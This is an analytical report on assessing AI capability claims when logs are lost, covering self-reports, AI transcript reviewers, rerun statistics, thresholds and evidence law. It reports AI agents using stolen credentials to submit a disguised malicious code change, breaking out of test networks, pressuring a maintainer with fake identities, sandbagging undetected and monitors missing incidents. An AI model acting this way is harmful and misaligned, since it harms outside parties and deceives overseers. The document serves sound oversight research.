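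The model's answers also depended on how the question was worded. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question was presented as a private note its operators would not read. When the researchers asked why it was continuing after it had conceded some chance of harm, it took back the concession in 56% of cases. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% or less.

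### Does an admission deserve more weight than a boast?

An AI agent's statement can deserve extra weight when it works against the agent's apparent goal. Courts have long given extra weight to statements that damage the person making them, because people seldom invent such things about themselves, and the same reasoning can apply to an agent.

Suppose the team thinks a system that used a leftover password would say so in its summary 20% of the time, and a system that found an unknown flaw would falsely report using a leftover password 2% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why an admission can be useful evidence even if it is rare. If the summary mentions a leftover password, the likelihood ratio is 10 in favour of that explanation. The system's claim to have got out had a ratio of only 1.5. If the summary doesn't mention a password, the ratio is about 0.8, so the team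 learns very little.

It is hard to decide what counts as damaging. To a safety team, "I got out of the network" sounds like a confession, but an agent in a hacking exercise may be reporting it as a success. "I found the administrator's password in a settings file" makes the feat less impressive, so the team should give that statement more weight if the system was trying to look capable.

One of the Hugging Face agents made such an admission after running a search that contained its flag, writing, "We just poisoned ourselves by querying exact full string". Agents that had seen their flag too early called themselves poisoned because they expected the scorer to disqualify them. This agent had nothing to gain from the admission, and an investigator could look for the search in the transcript.

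An admission is weaker evidence when someone has asked for it. Anthropic told the internal research model that it had accepted evidence of a simulation too easily and explained away the rest, then asked whether this was biased. Every answer conceded the point at least partly, and 60% conceded it fully. A separate test indicated that the model had been biased. It had labelled 31% of the evidence as real, while another instance shown the same evidence piece by piece labelled 66% as real. But a model that agreed with any criticism would also concede every time. The concession would be stronger evidence if the same model rejected the charge in transcripts where its reasoning had been fair.

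Developers can also train models to confess. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to disclose, when given a particular prompt, any rules it had broken in its latest response. OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting misbehaviour, hoping to make it more honest without making it worse at its tasks. This may well make the model's reports more useful. But once a model is rewarded for confessing, a confession is no longer against its interest, so the argument from self-interest doesn't apply. An evaluator would need to know how often the model confesses to things it did and how often it confesses to things it didn't do.

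### What happened when AI systems read the records

METR gave much of its Hugging Face analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, often run as large groups of agents that delegated work to other agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which METR's three investigators could only spot-check. METR caught several errors late. One agent had missed a large amount of data when it made an early figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

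METR also found that the model often uncritically adopted the view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and had given the change a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked another analysis agent to look again, and it replied that the first write-up may, if anything, have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the repository's owner might have too.

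METR worries that the AI-written summaries were too charitable about the agents' motives and exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The exaggeration matters more for a capability decision, because an evaluator who relies on such a summary may credit the agent with more skill than it showed.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also an odd choice of investigator, since some of the attacking agents were instances of it. METR did not notice the model lying but isn't confident it would have caught a lie. It suggests that reading about agents colluding may have made the model more inclined to collude. METR thinks different prompts could have reduced some of the errors, and that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of them.

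Anthropic found a related problem when it tested whether AI monitors that read an agent's reasoning after the fact would have flagged the company's incidents. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the agent's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

An AI reader can also miss evidence by never opening the right files. For its July review, Anthropic selected about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It relied on AI agents to search them, partly because there were so many and partly to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed another set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

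Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of a search method. A method that caught only half of all incidents would still catch all four one time in sixteen, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it set up the search. Claude also could not find any incident that the first scan failed to flag.

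### Conditions for using an AI account

An evaluator should treat an AI system's account as a lead, meaning a reason to look for a particular record. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* takes this approach to the company's own AI monitor, telling developers that a flag means an agent's actions need review and does not establish that the agent disobeyed its instructions. In the invented case, the closing summary gives the team a good reason to request the gateway's records for the ten minutes after the log stops. If those records show a break-out, the team should base its conclusion mainly on them.

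An account is more valuable when it contains details that only the actor could have known and that someone can check. If the closing summary gives the exact text of an unusual error message from the gateway, and the administrator finds that message in the gateway's records, the system very probably reached the gateway. The team has to check that the message doesn't appear in the test instructions, public documentation or anywhere else the system could have read it. This works only for text written during the run, because a new instance has no private knowledge of the run. It fails if agents share notes, as they did in the Hugging Face attack, because one agent could then describe in detail a break-in that another carried out.

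The AI system that reviews the records should be a different model from the one under review, preferably from another developer, so that the two are less likely to share blind spots. It also helps to withhold the agent's reasoning from the reviewer at first. In Anthropic's experiment, the instances that recognised the real internet were the same model as the agent, but they saw the evidence without the hours of reasoning in which the agent had explained it away. The reasoning should not be hidden altogether, because GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed a great deal only there. One AI reviewer could work from the actions alone and another from the full transcript, and people could examine any run on which the two disagree.

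People should also check a random sample of the AI reader's work, drawn from all the transcripts, not just those it flagged or chose to open. If they read 59 randomly chosen transcripts and find that the AI reader judged every one correctly, they can rule out an error rate above about 5% with 95% confidence. That is good enough for common errors but almost useless for rare events. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of about 141,000, so a random sample of 59 would have had about a 1 in 400 chance of including any of them. To test whether the AI reader can spot such rare events, the team would have to hide known examples among the transcripts and count how many it finds.

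## Can running the test again replace the lost record?

The team in the invented case can also rebuild the test network, start the AI system again and record everything this time. If the system breaks out by exploiting an unknown flaw, the team will have a complete log of the capability it was worried about, and can credit that capability without settling what happened on the first night.

The new log doesn't show what happened in the missing forty minutes. The system can exploit the flaw, but it may have used a leftover password that night instead, or a colleague may have opened a connection. The rerun does make the flaw a more likely explanation, because it shows that the system could have exploited it. The team mainly needs to know what the system can do to choose safeguards for the next round of testing, but a rerun can't establish what happened that night, which the team needs to know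 before it can explain the incident to the owner of the outside server.

### How many reruns it takes

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so two runs of the same test will differ and one failure is weak evidence. If a system succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one success, that figure has to be 5% or less, so the number of runs needed is

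*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Success rate per run | Reruns for a 95% chance of at least one success | Chance that ten reruns all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 0.01% |
| 30% | 9 | 3% |
| 10% | 29 | 35% |
| 1% | 299 | 90% |

Suppose the team thinks there is a 50% chance that the system can break out. If a system with that ability would succeed in 30% of runs, ten failed reruns lower the team's estimate to 3%. If it would succeed in only 1% of runs, the same ten failures lower the estimate only to 47%. A rate that low is quite plausible when the original event was one surprising run among hundreds.

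Long series of reruns need good logs too. If a scorer wrongly passes one failed run in 200, a system with no ability has a 78% chance of at least one false success in 299 runs. Somebody therefore has to read the log of each success. They also have to check the failures, because the system may not have tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on purpose without being detected.

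The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and the success rate is constant. Neither assumption was safe in the case that UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes. In July 2026 the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, which could use the internet to download tools. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, it would take 13 runs with Mythos 5 or 104 with GPT-5.6 Sol to have a 95% chance of seeing such behaviour again. But one agent had left public messages telling others how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. If those traces were removed, the rate might be lower and 13 runs might be too few.

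Reruns can all fail for the same reason. If there is a one in five chance that the rebuilt network lacks the only flaw the AI system could exploit, the chance of seeing even one success can't exceed 80%, however many times the team repeats the test.

### Results from UK AISI's simulated networks

UK AISI's repeated runs of a long hacking test called The Last Ones illustrate these numbers. The test simulates a company network, which UK AISI describes as having about 20 machines across four subnets. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability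 advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model.

An evaluator who has lost the log of an April success may not know how many reruns it would take to get another. If the model succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Nine reruns would very likely produce a success if the true rate were 30%, but at 7% the evaluator would need more than forty for the same chance.

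The rise from 3 to 6 is also weak evidence of improvement. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint is probably better, because it also solved Cooling Tower, a second network that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Results for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones varied too. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 2 of 10, while UK AISI's May post reports 3 of 10.

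By December 2026, newer models had solved a much harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short one more. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Twelve successes in twelve UK AISI runs rule out success rates below about 78% at the 95% confidence level. If the institute lost the log of one of those runs, one rerun would probably succeed too. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the institute had expected no public model to solve Zero Energy in 2026. Evaluators should therefore be wary of dismissing a success whose log is lost just because it seems beyond current models.

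### What has to match

To repeat a test, an evaluator needs to match at least the model checkpoint, harness, tools, token budget (how much text the model may process in a run), safeguards and environment.

The same model name can refer to more than one checkpoint. OpenAI warns that the scores it gives for older models may come from later versions and differ from those published at launch. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so someone who repeats the test with the public model may be using a different checkpoint.

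A model can fail a task it is able to do if its token budget is too small. UK AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its shorter hacking tasks, which keeps results comparable over time, but it says this limit and its simple harness understate what models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once the limit was removed. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

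UK AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. Rerunning the test with them on might produce only refusals, which would show that the safeguards work but not whether the models have the ability.

A rerun has to reproduce the original environment, including any mistakes in its set-up. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. UK AISI had missed the error in its review and plans to correct it. A model's failure on the corrected network would be weak evidence against the earlier successes. An evaluator should keep a full copy of the environment, because a written description would leave out errors that nobody had noticed.

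In some of UK AISI's July runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. In the Hugging Face case, thousands of agents shared a server, so rerunning the test with a single agent would not recreate the conditions in which they cooperated.

If the rerun allows fewer tokens or uses stronger defences than the original test, a success is still convincing but a failure is not, because the original conditions were easier. If the rerun is easier than the original, a failure is more informative and a success less so.

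### Repeating only part of the test

If a full rerun isn't possible, the team can repeat only the decisive step. In the invented case, it would place the system in front of the gateway and see whether it gets through. This takes much less work than repeating the whole night, and it can make a failure easier to interpret. For example, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April, getting stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. UK AISI said this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial control systems. Starting the model at the control systems would test that directly.

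But a success at one step can make the system look more capable than it is. If a system completes each of 32 steps 96% of the time, and any failed step ends the run, it will finish only about 27% of runs. The team also tells the system where to look by starting it at the gateway, and working that out may have been the hardest part.

The team could also continue the run many times from its last saved state. It would need a copy of the test machines as they were at the five-hour mark and the text the system was reading then. This kind of rerun is the most informative about the missing forty minutes because the system starts with what it had already found that night. If the system gets out using the administrator's password in 12 of 20 continuations, the leftover password becomes a much better explanation. If it doesn't get out in any of the 20, the team can rule out a success rate above about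 14% from that point, and a colleague's connection becomes a more likely explanation.

A rerun can replace the lost record only if the test machines are real. If another AI model invents the results of tool calls, as in some of Anthropic's replays, the rerun can't show whether an attack would have worked.

The team can also test a related model. If a weaker model succeeds under the same conditions, the original probably could have too, but a weaker model's failure is poor evidence that the original would have failed. For example, a team that used GPT-5.6 Sol as a substitute for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy would have seen only failures.

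### When the model or the flaw is gone

The model may be unavailable, as the main internal one was in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use that model either, because the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" after the incident. Restricting a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, and a later rerun should still be possible because the model was encrypted rather than deleted.

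Once a company has patched the flaw that an agent exploited, a rerun on the current software tests whether the agent can find a different one. The evaluator can instead install the old version on an isolated network if someone recorded which version it was and kept a copy.

The model should also have been trained before the flaw became public. A newer checkpoint may have learned the attack from published reports, and its success would then show only that it can use a known method. UK AISI turned off internet access for Zero Energy, which prevents a model from looking up an attack, but the model could still remember one from its training data.

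### When repeating the test is too dangerous or costly

UK AISI could not responsibly repeat its July test unchanged. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. A human maintainer refused. The institute stopped all related evaluations, disabled internal access to its most capable models and began adding tighter network controls.

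An evaluator can rerun the test with simulated people and websites instead of real ones. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes tests of a newer model on the same kind of attack. Building a working attack in a simulation is good evidence of an agent's technical skill, but weaker evidence that it could deceive a real maintainer, because a simulated one may be easier to fool. A failure is also ambiguous, because an agent that recognises the simulation may behave differently.

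Cost is less of an obstacle to rerunning a test when success is common than when it is rare. On Zero Energy, the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security. At GPT-6 Astra's medians, nine reruns would cost about $3,900. The 299 reruns needed for a 1% success rate would cost about $128,000 and take about 17 months if run one after another. The true cost would probably be higher, because a failing agent may use its whole budget.

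Running the tests in parallel would save time, but each agent would need its own isolated copy of the network. If the environment is lost, rebuilding it may take more work than repeating the runs. The Zero Energy environment took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

### The access METR asks for

METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR thinks those researchers need. METR made the proposal before its own investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, in which it got only part of that access.

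| What METR asks for | What it had in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main internal model |
| Complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
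| AI searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because the behaviour's origins in training were out of scope |

For a still deeper investigation, METR suggests ablations, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

Running the models would help answer questions that even complete transcripts can't. METR wants investigators to find out whether an agent would have done something worse under different circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. A log shows only what the agent did in the circumstances it encountered, so investigators need to change the conditions and run it again to learn how it would act in others.

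METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Meanwhile, the developer will want to restrict the model, patch the software and correct the test. It can do this and still allow a later rerun if it first saves the checkpoint, harness and environment, and agrees with the investigators on how they can run them in isolation.

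## How sure must an evaluator be, and who bears the doubt?

A team waiting for a rerun still has decisions to make. In the invented case, the next overnight test may be due to start in a few hours, the owner of the outside server wants an explanation, and a colleague may want to announce that the system broke out. These decisions rest on the same evidence but don't all require the same degree of certainty.

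### When a probability is high enough

A false alarm means acting on a claim that turns out to be false. A miss means failing to act on a claim that is true. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a miss and *p* the probability that the claim is true. If the team acts, it pays *F* with probability 1 − *p*, so its average cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it does nothing, its average cost is *pM*. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which is the same as

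*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the team should act when the probability is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. The threshold rises to 90% if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss.

The team put the chance that the system exploited an unknown flaw at about 24%. With invented costs, four decisions that depend on this claim might look like this:

| Decision | Assumed costs | Act above |
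|---|---|---|
| Keep the system off the network tonight | A miss costs 19 times as much | 5% |
| Add safeguards against attacks through unknown flaws | A miss costs 9 times as much | 10% |
| Spend a month redesigning the gateway | Equal | 50% |
| Announce that the system exploited an unknown flaw | A false alarm costs 9 times as much | 90% |

At 24%, the team should keep the system off the network and add the safeguards, but it should not redesign the gateway or announce that the system exploited an unknown flaw. It shouldn't announce the opposite either, because that has only a 76% chance of being true. It can publish its estimate or say that it doesn't know yet.

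Rough figures are often good enough. The colleague who thought break-outs much rarer would put the chance at about 19%, which leads to the same four decisions. If the threshold for adding safeguards were 20%, the disagreement would matter, and the team would have a good reason to get the gateway's records before deciding.

Thresholds are lower for actions the team can undo. If the team pauses testing and clears the system a week later, the false alarm has delayed testing by a week.

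The formula doesn't specify whose costs to count. Suppose a false alarm costs a developer one unit in delay, while a miss costs the developer one unit and the public nine. If everyone's costs count, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. A developer that counted only its own costs would wait until it was 50% sure. It could assess the evidence correctly and still leave the public with most of the risk.

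### Ratings given without proof

Developers have already acted on claims they could not establish. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines High and Critical levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards for each. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry under this framework. The *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to be cautious. The *GPT-5* system card reports the same decision about gpt-5-thinking, for the same reason.

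OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how such a decision can work in cybersecurity. OpenAI looked at past attacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose a benchmark for each skill and gave each benchmark a "canary threshold." Falling short of any threshold counts against a High rating, but passing all three doesn't prove that a model is High, because the tests leave out difficulties such as defenders who notice the attack. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI treated it as High while admitting that it could not be certain.

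A few runs can matter a lot near such a threshold. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI used to measure consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, while GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged not consistent enough for High, scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102. Other evidence also contributed to both ratings, but a developer that lost a handful of logs could place a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

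When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that they don't hide what the model can do. This can make a large difference, since GPT-5.2-thinking refused or held back part of its answer 30% of the time on one biology test. Evaluators could also count lost runs as successes when they compare a result with a safety threshold.

In August 2026 OpenAI restricted internal work with Astra, an unreleased model, weeks before it was ready to claim that the model had reached the Critical level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule this out. It had reached this view the night before, after a few days of preliminary tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring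 to all of the model's use as an agent, including in training.

OpenAI made the firm claim 25 days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then, Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. The model might have learned some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox. OpenAI evidently needed less certainty to pause work than to call Astra Critical.

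Anthropic took a similar approach when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards before deciding whether the model needed them. These safeguards are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that the company had not yet found to be sufficiently far below one. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on the key tests, so the company could not rule out the need for ASL-3. If further testing cleared the model, Anthropic could remove the protections.

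OpenAI and Anthropic made these decisions because their test results were inconclusive, not because logs were missing. Applying the same caution to missing logs is an inference, but a reasonable one if the missing part could have shown the model succeeding.

### Three rules for missing evidence

Under a **"no log, no credit"** rule, a demonstration counts for nothing without a full log. Kirgis and colleagues come closest to this position. They call logs necessary for a credible evaluation but don't say that an unlogged demonstration counts for nothing. Some benchmark developers imply the rule when they score a run with no result as a failure.

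The best argument for the rule is that it is easy to apply and hard to manipulate. Anyone with access can check whether a log exists, while estimating a probability takes judgement. The rule also gives people who want credit for a success a strong reason to keep good records.

The main objection is that the rule treats the probability as zero whatever the other evidence shows, so it would never lead to action, however low the safety threshold. The rule suits a company's boasts much better, since a public claim already needs near certainty.

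**One rule is to treat a capability as shown unless it has been ruled out.** OpenAI and Anthropic followed this rule in the decisions above. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also supports it. It calls the precautionary rating of ChatGPT agent a practice that other developers should copy.

The rule is reasonable because missing a dangerous capability will often do far more harm than taking precautions against one that doesn't exist. It also puts the burden on the developer, which is usually best able to keep the log. A developer that loses its evidence has to keep the safeguards in place until it can produce more evidence.

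A capability is very hard to rule out, even with complete records, so evaluators who applied the rule strictly might eventually treat every advanced model as dangerous. The rating would then no longer help anyone decide which models need the most attention. In February 2026 Anthropic described this problem with its threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore committed to writing sabotage risk reports for all its more capable future models, whether or not they crossed the threshold.

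Precautions also have drawbacks. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems. It is also hard for outsiders to judge whether the precautions are proportionate, because "cannot rule out" could mean a probability of 2% or 60%.

Under **graded credit**, the evaluator states how probable the claim is and describes the gap in the record. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* supports the general approach by asking evaluators to report uncertainty, limitations and possible sources of error. In its example, when a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the evaluator should also report the 95% confidence interval, from 74% to 89%. METR took the same approach when it published how much of the Hugging Face message board's activity its transcripts covered.

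Graded credit preserves the most information. A developer, a regulator and a company thinking of buying the system face different consequences if they are wrong, and each can compare the same estimate with its own threshold.

The estimate may look more scientific than it is, and readers may remember the number but forget the gap in the logs. A developer that dislikes the consequences can keep arguing about whether 24% should have been 9%. Writing down the thresholds before the test helps, because a team that has already agreed to add safeguards above 10% can't quietly raise the threshold after seeing the result.

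Graded credit is the right way to state a belief. Evaluators can still use the stricter rules for decisions where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, as long as they don't treat the resulting decisions as findings about what happened.

### Who gains when nobody can check

A developer may benefit from missing a log that would have shown something dangerous. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. A less scrupulous company could avoid such a delay by failing to record the run that would have prompted it. Putting off repairs to an unreliable recorder would be enough, without anyone deleting a log.

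Companies in other industries have sometimes hidden safety evidence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its medicine Vioxx for five years. These cases don't show how often AI companies hide such evidence.

The same developer may gain from an impressive success that nobody can verify, because it attracts customers and investors. A testing group may also get attention for finding something alarming, a security vendor may get customers, and a rival may benefit if regulators restrict its competitor. The team in the invented case has an interest too, because an unknown flaw would embarrass it less than a password it left in a settings file.

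Some of these interests favor the more alarming account and others favor the less alarming one, so an evaluator can't correct for them by always believing the same kind of account.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that outside evaluators are less likely to miss a capability when they have deeper access to a model, and less likely to exaggerate one when they have more time and information. Outside evaluation also makes it harder for developers to disclose only the runs they like. But access is often limited. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that wider access could leak company secrets and take up staff time, though they think companies can manage both.

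Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. This disclosure helps readers decide where more checking is needed, but not how far to adjust an estimate.

### How courts handle lost evidence

Courts often decide cases without all the records. They sometimes draw an adverse inference, assuming that a missing record would have hurt the party that lost it. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records.

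The rule, as quoted in a court order in *MB Realty Group, Inc. et al v. Gaston County Board of Education*, applies when a party should have preserved information for a lawsuit but failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the lost information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harmed another party's case, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". Before drawing an adverse inference, however, the court must find that the party that lost the information specifically intended to deprive someone else of it (Allman 2024).

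The law was stricter in parts of the country before December 2015. *Rule 37(e)* (2015) lists several federal appeals courts that had accepted negligence as sufficient grounds for an adverse inference, at least in some circumstances. According to the official committee note, which e-Discovery Team reproduces, the differing standards had led parties to spend too much on preserving records for fear of severe penalties. The new rule did not change the law on physical evidence. *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017) quotes the head of the drafting subcommittee, who said the new rule was meant to encourage reasonable preservation, repair any harm and deter deliberate loss.

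An AI evaluator can follow the same order as a court applying the rule, which considers whether other evidence can replace the lost record before it considers intent. An investigator who starts by asking who is to blame for the lost log may be slow to request the gateway's records.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), takes another approach. It covers compensation for harm from defective products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The person claiming compensation must normally prove that the product was defective, but the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* notes that they can ask a court for relevant evidence "at the disposal of the manufacturer". If the manufacturer doesn't disclose it, the court presumes a defect unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. Mondaq's *Radical Changes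 to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted* adds that a plausible claim may be enough to obtain disclosure, and that in certain circumstances the claimant need only show that a defect was likely.

The EU presumption doesn't require proof of bad intent. But if a failed disk destroyed a log, the manufacturer no longer has it at its disposal, so it is doubtful whether failing to produce it would trigger the presumption. The claimant might still be able to use a different presumption.

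European courts have also accepted evidence about a group in place of evidence about one item. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 ruling on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from product groups with unusually high failure rates. The Court of Justice held that courts could find a device defective without proof that the device itself was faulty. An evaluator reasons similarly when using other, well-recorded runs that show a model can exploit unknown flaws as evidence about a run with incomplete logs.

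### Should an honest failure count against the developer?

The cause of a log's loss matters more than who was at fault. Suppose an evaluator thinks an agent has a 50% chance of having broken out, then learns that its log stopped early. If break-outs disable the recorder 30% of the time and other runs lose their logs 3% of the time, the loss has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the estimate to 91%. If the evaluator then finds that a storage failure cut off every log that night, including those of agents doing harmless work, the ratio falls to about 1 and the estimate returns to about 50%.

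An honest failure to keep logs should not by itself lead anyone to assume the worst about what they contained. But the US test of intent is too narrow for AI evaluations, because it considers only what people did. An agent that took over the test machine may have stopped the recorder itself. The missing log would then be evidence of what the agent can do, even if nobody at the company did anything wrong.

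It can also be unclear which conclusion is the adverse one. Suppose a company tells investors that its system can find unknown flaws, tells a regulator that it can't, and then loses the log. An inference against the company would be that the system lacks the ability in the investors' case and has it in the regulator's. Adverse inferences can be fair to a party that lost evidence, but they don't reliably establish what is true.

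Deliberate deletion is different, because people usually destroy records that they expect to hurt them. The evaluator still has to consider what the company wanted to hide, because the deletion alone doesn't show whether it was a dangerous capability, a careless test set-up or a customer's private data.

After an honest failure, an evaluator can leave its probability estimate unchanged and still make the developer bear the burden of the uncertainty. The developer could keep extra safeguards in place, fund a rerun and send future logs to a machine that the agent can't reach. Like the milder measures under Rule 37(e), these steps repair the harm without requiring the evaluator to assume what the log contained. They also give the developer a reason to keep better records.

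### What developers have to keep

The law on AI records is mostly about systems in use. As *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery. The article doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or what to conclude when one is missing. It usually wouldn't cover a hacking test that a developer runs before release.

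The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models deals with tests more directly. An appendix to the code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, according to *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, Britain and the United States. Charnock and colleagues add that signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, a term that the code leaves vague. A developer that has lost the inputs and settings of a run will struggle to show that anyone could reproduce it. But the reproducibility requirement gives no rule for how much to believe about the original run.

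The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, required large developers to record their safety tests where reasonably possible, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep the information for five years after a model went out of use. The "reasonably possible" limit would probably have excused an honest recording failure, and the Act gave no rule for interpreting such a failure. The governor signed the Act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, so the June 2025 version may not match developers' current duties.

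The most detailed advice on which records to keep is non-binding guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It says evaluators should retain full logs, including the model's inputs and outputs, its interactions with the test environment and the work of any AI judge. They should also record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and the settings. Each log should be labelled as a trial run or the final test, which would make it harder to claim that a failed run with a missing log was only a trial. The guidance does not cover agent tests or the interpretation of results, though it says many of its practices also apply to agents.

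STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed after consulting 23 experts, covers what developers publish. Its first version deals with chemical and biological benchmarks, and it assesses the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. Several of its questions would help with a damaged record:

- What results would have ruled the capability in or out?
- Which exact version of the model did the evaluators test, and with which safeguards?
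- How many runs were there, and how uncertain is the result?
- What would show the conclusion to be wrong, and did the evaluators write that down in advance?
- Did anyone disagree about what the results meant?

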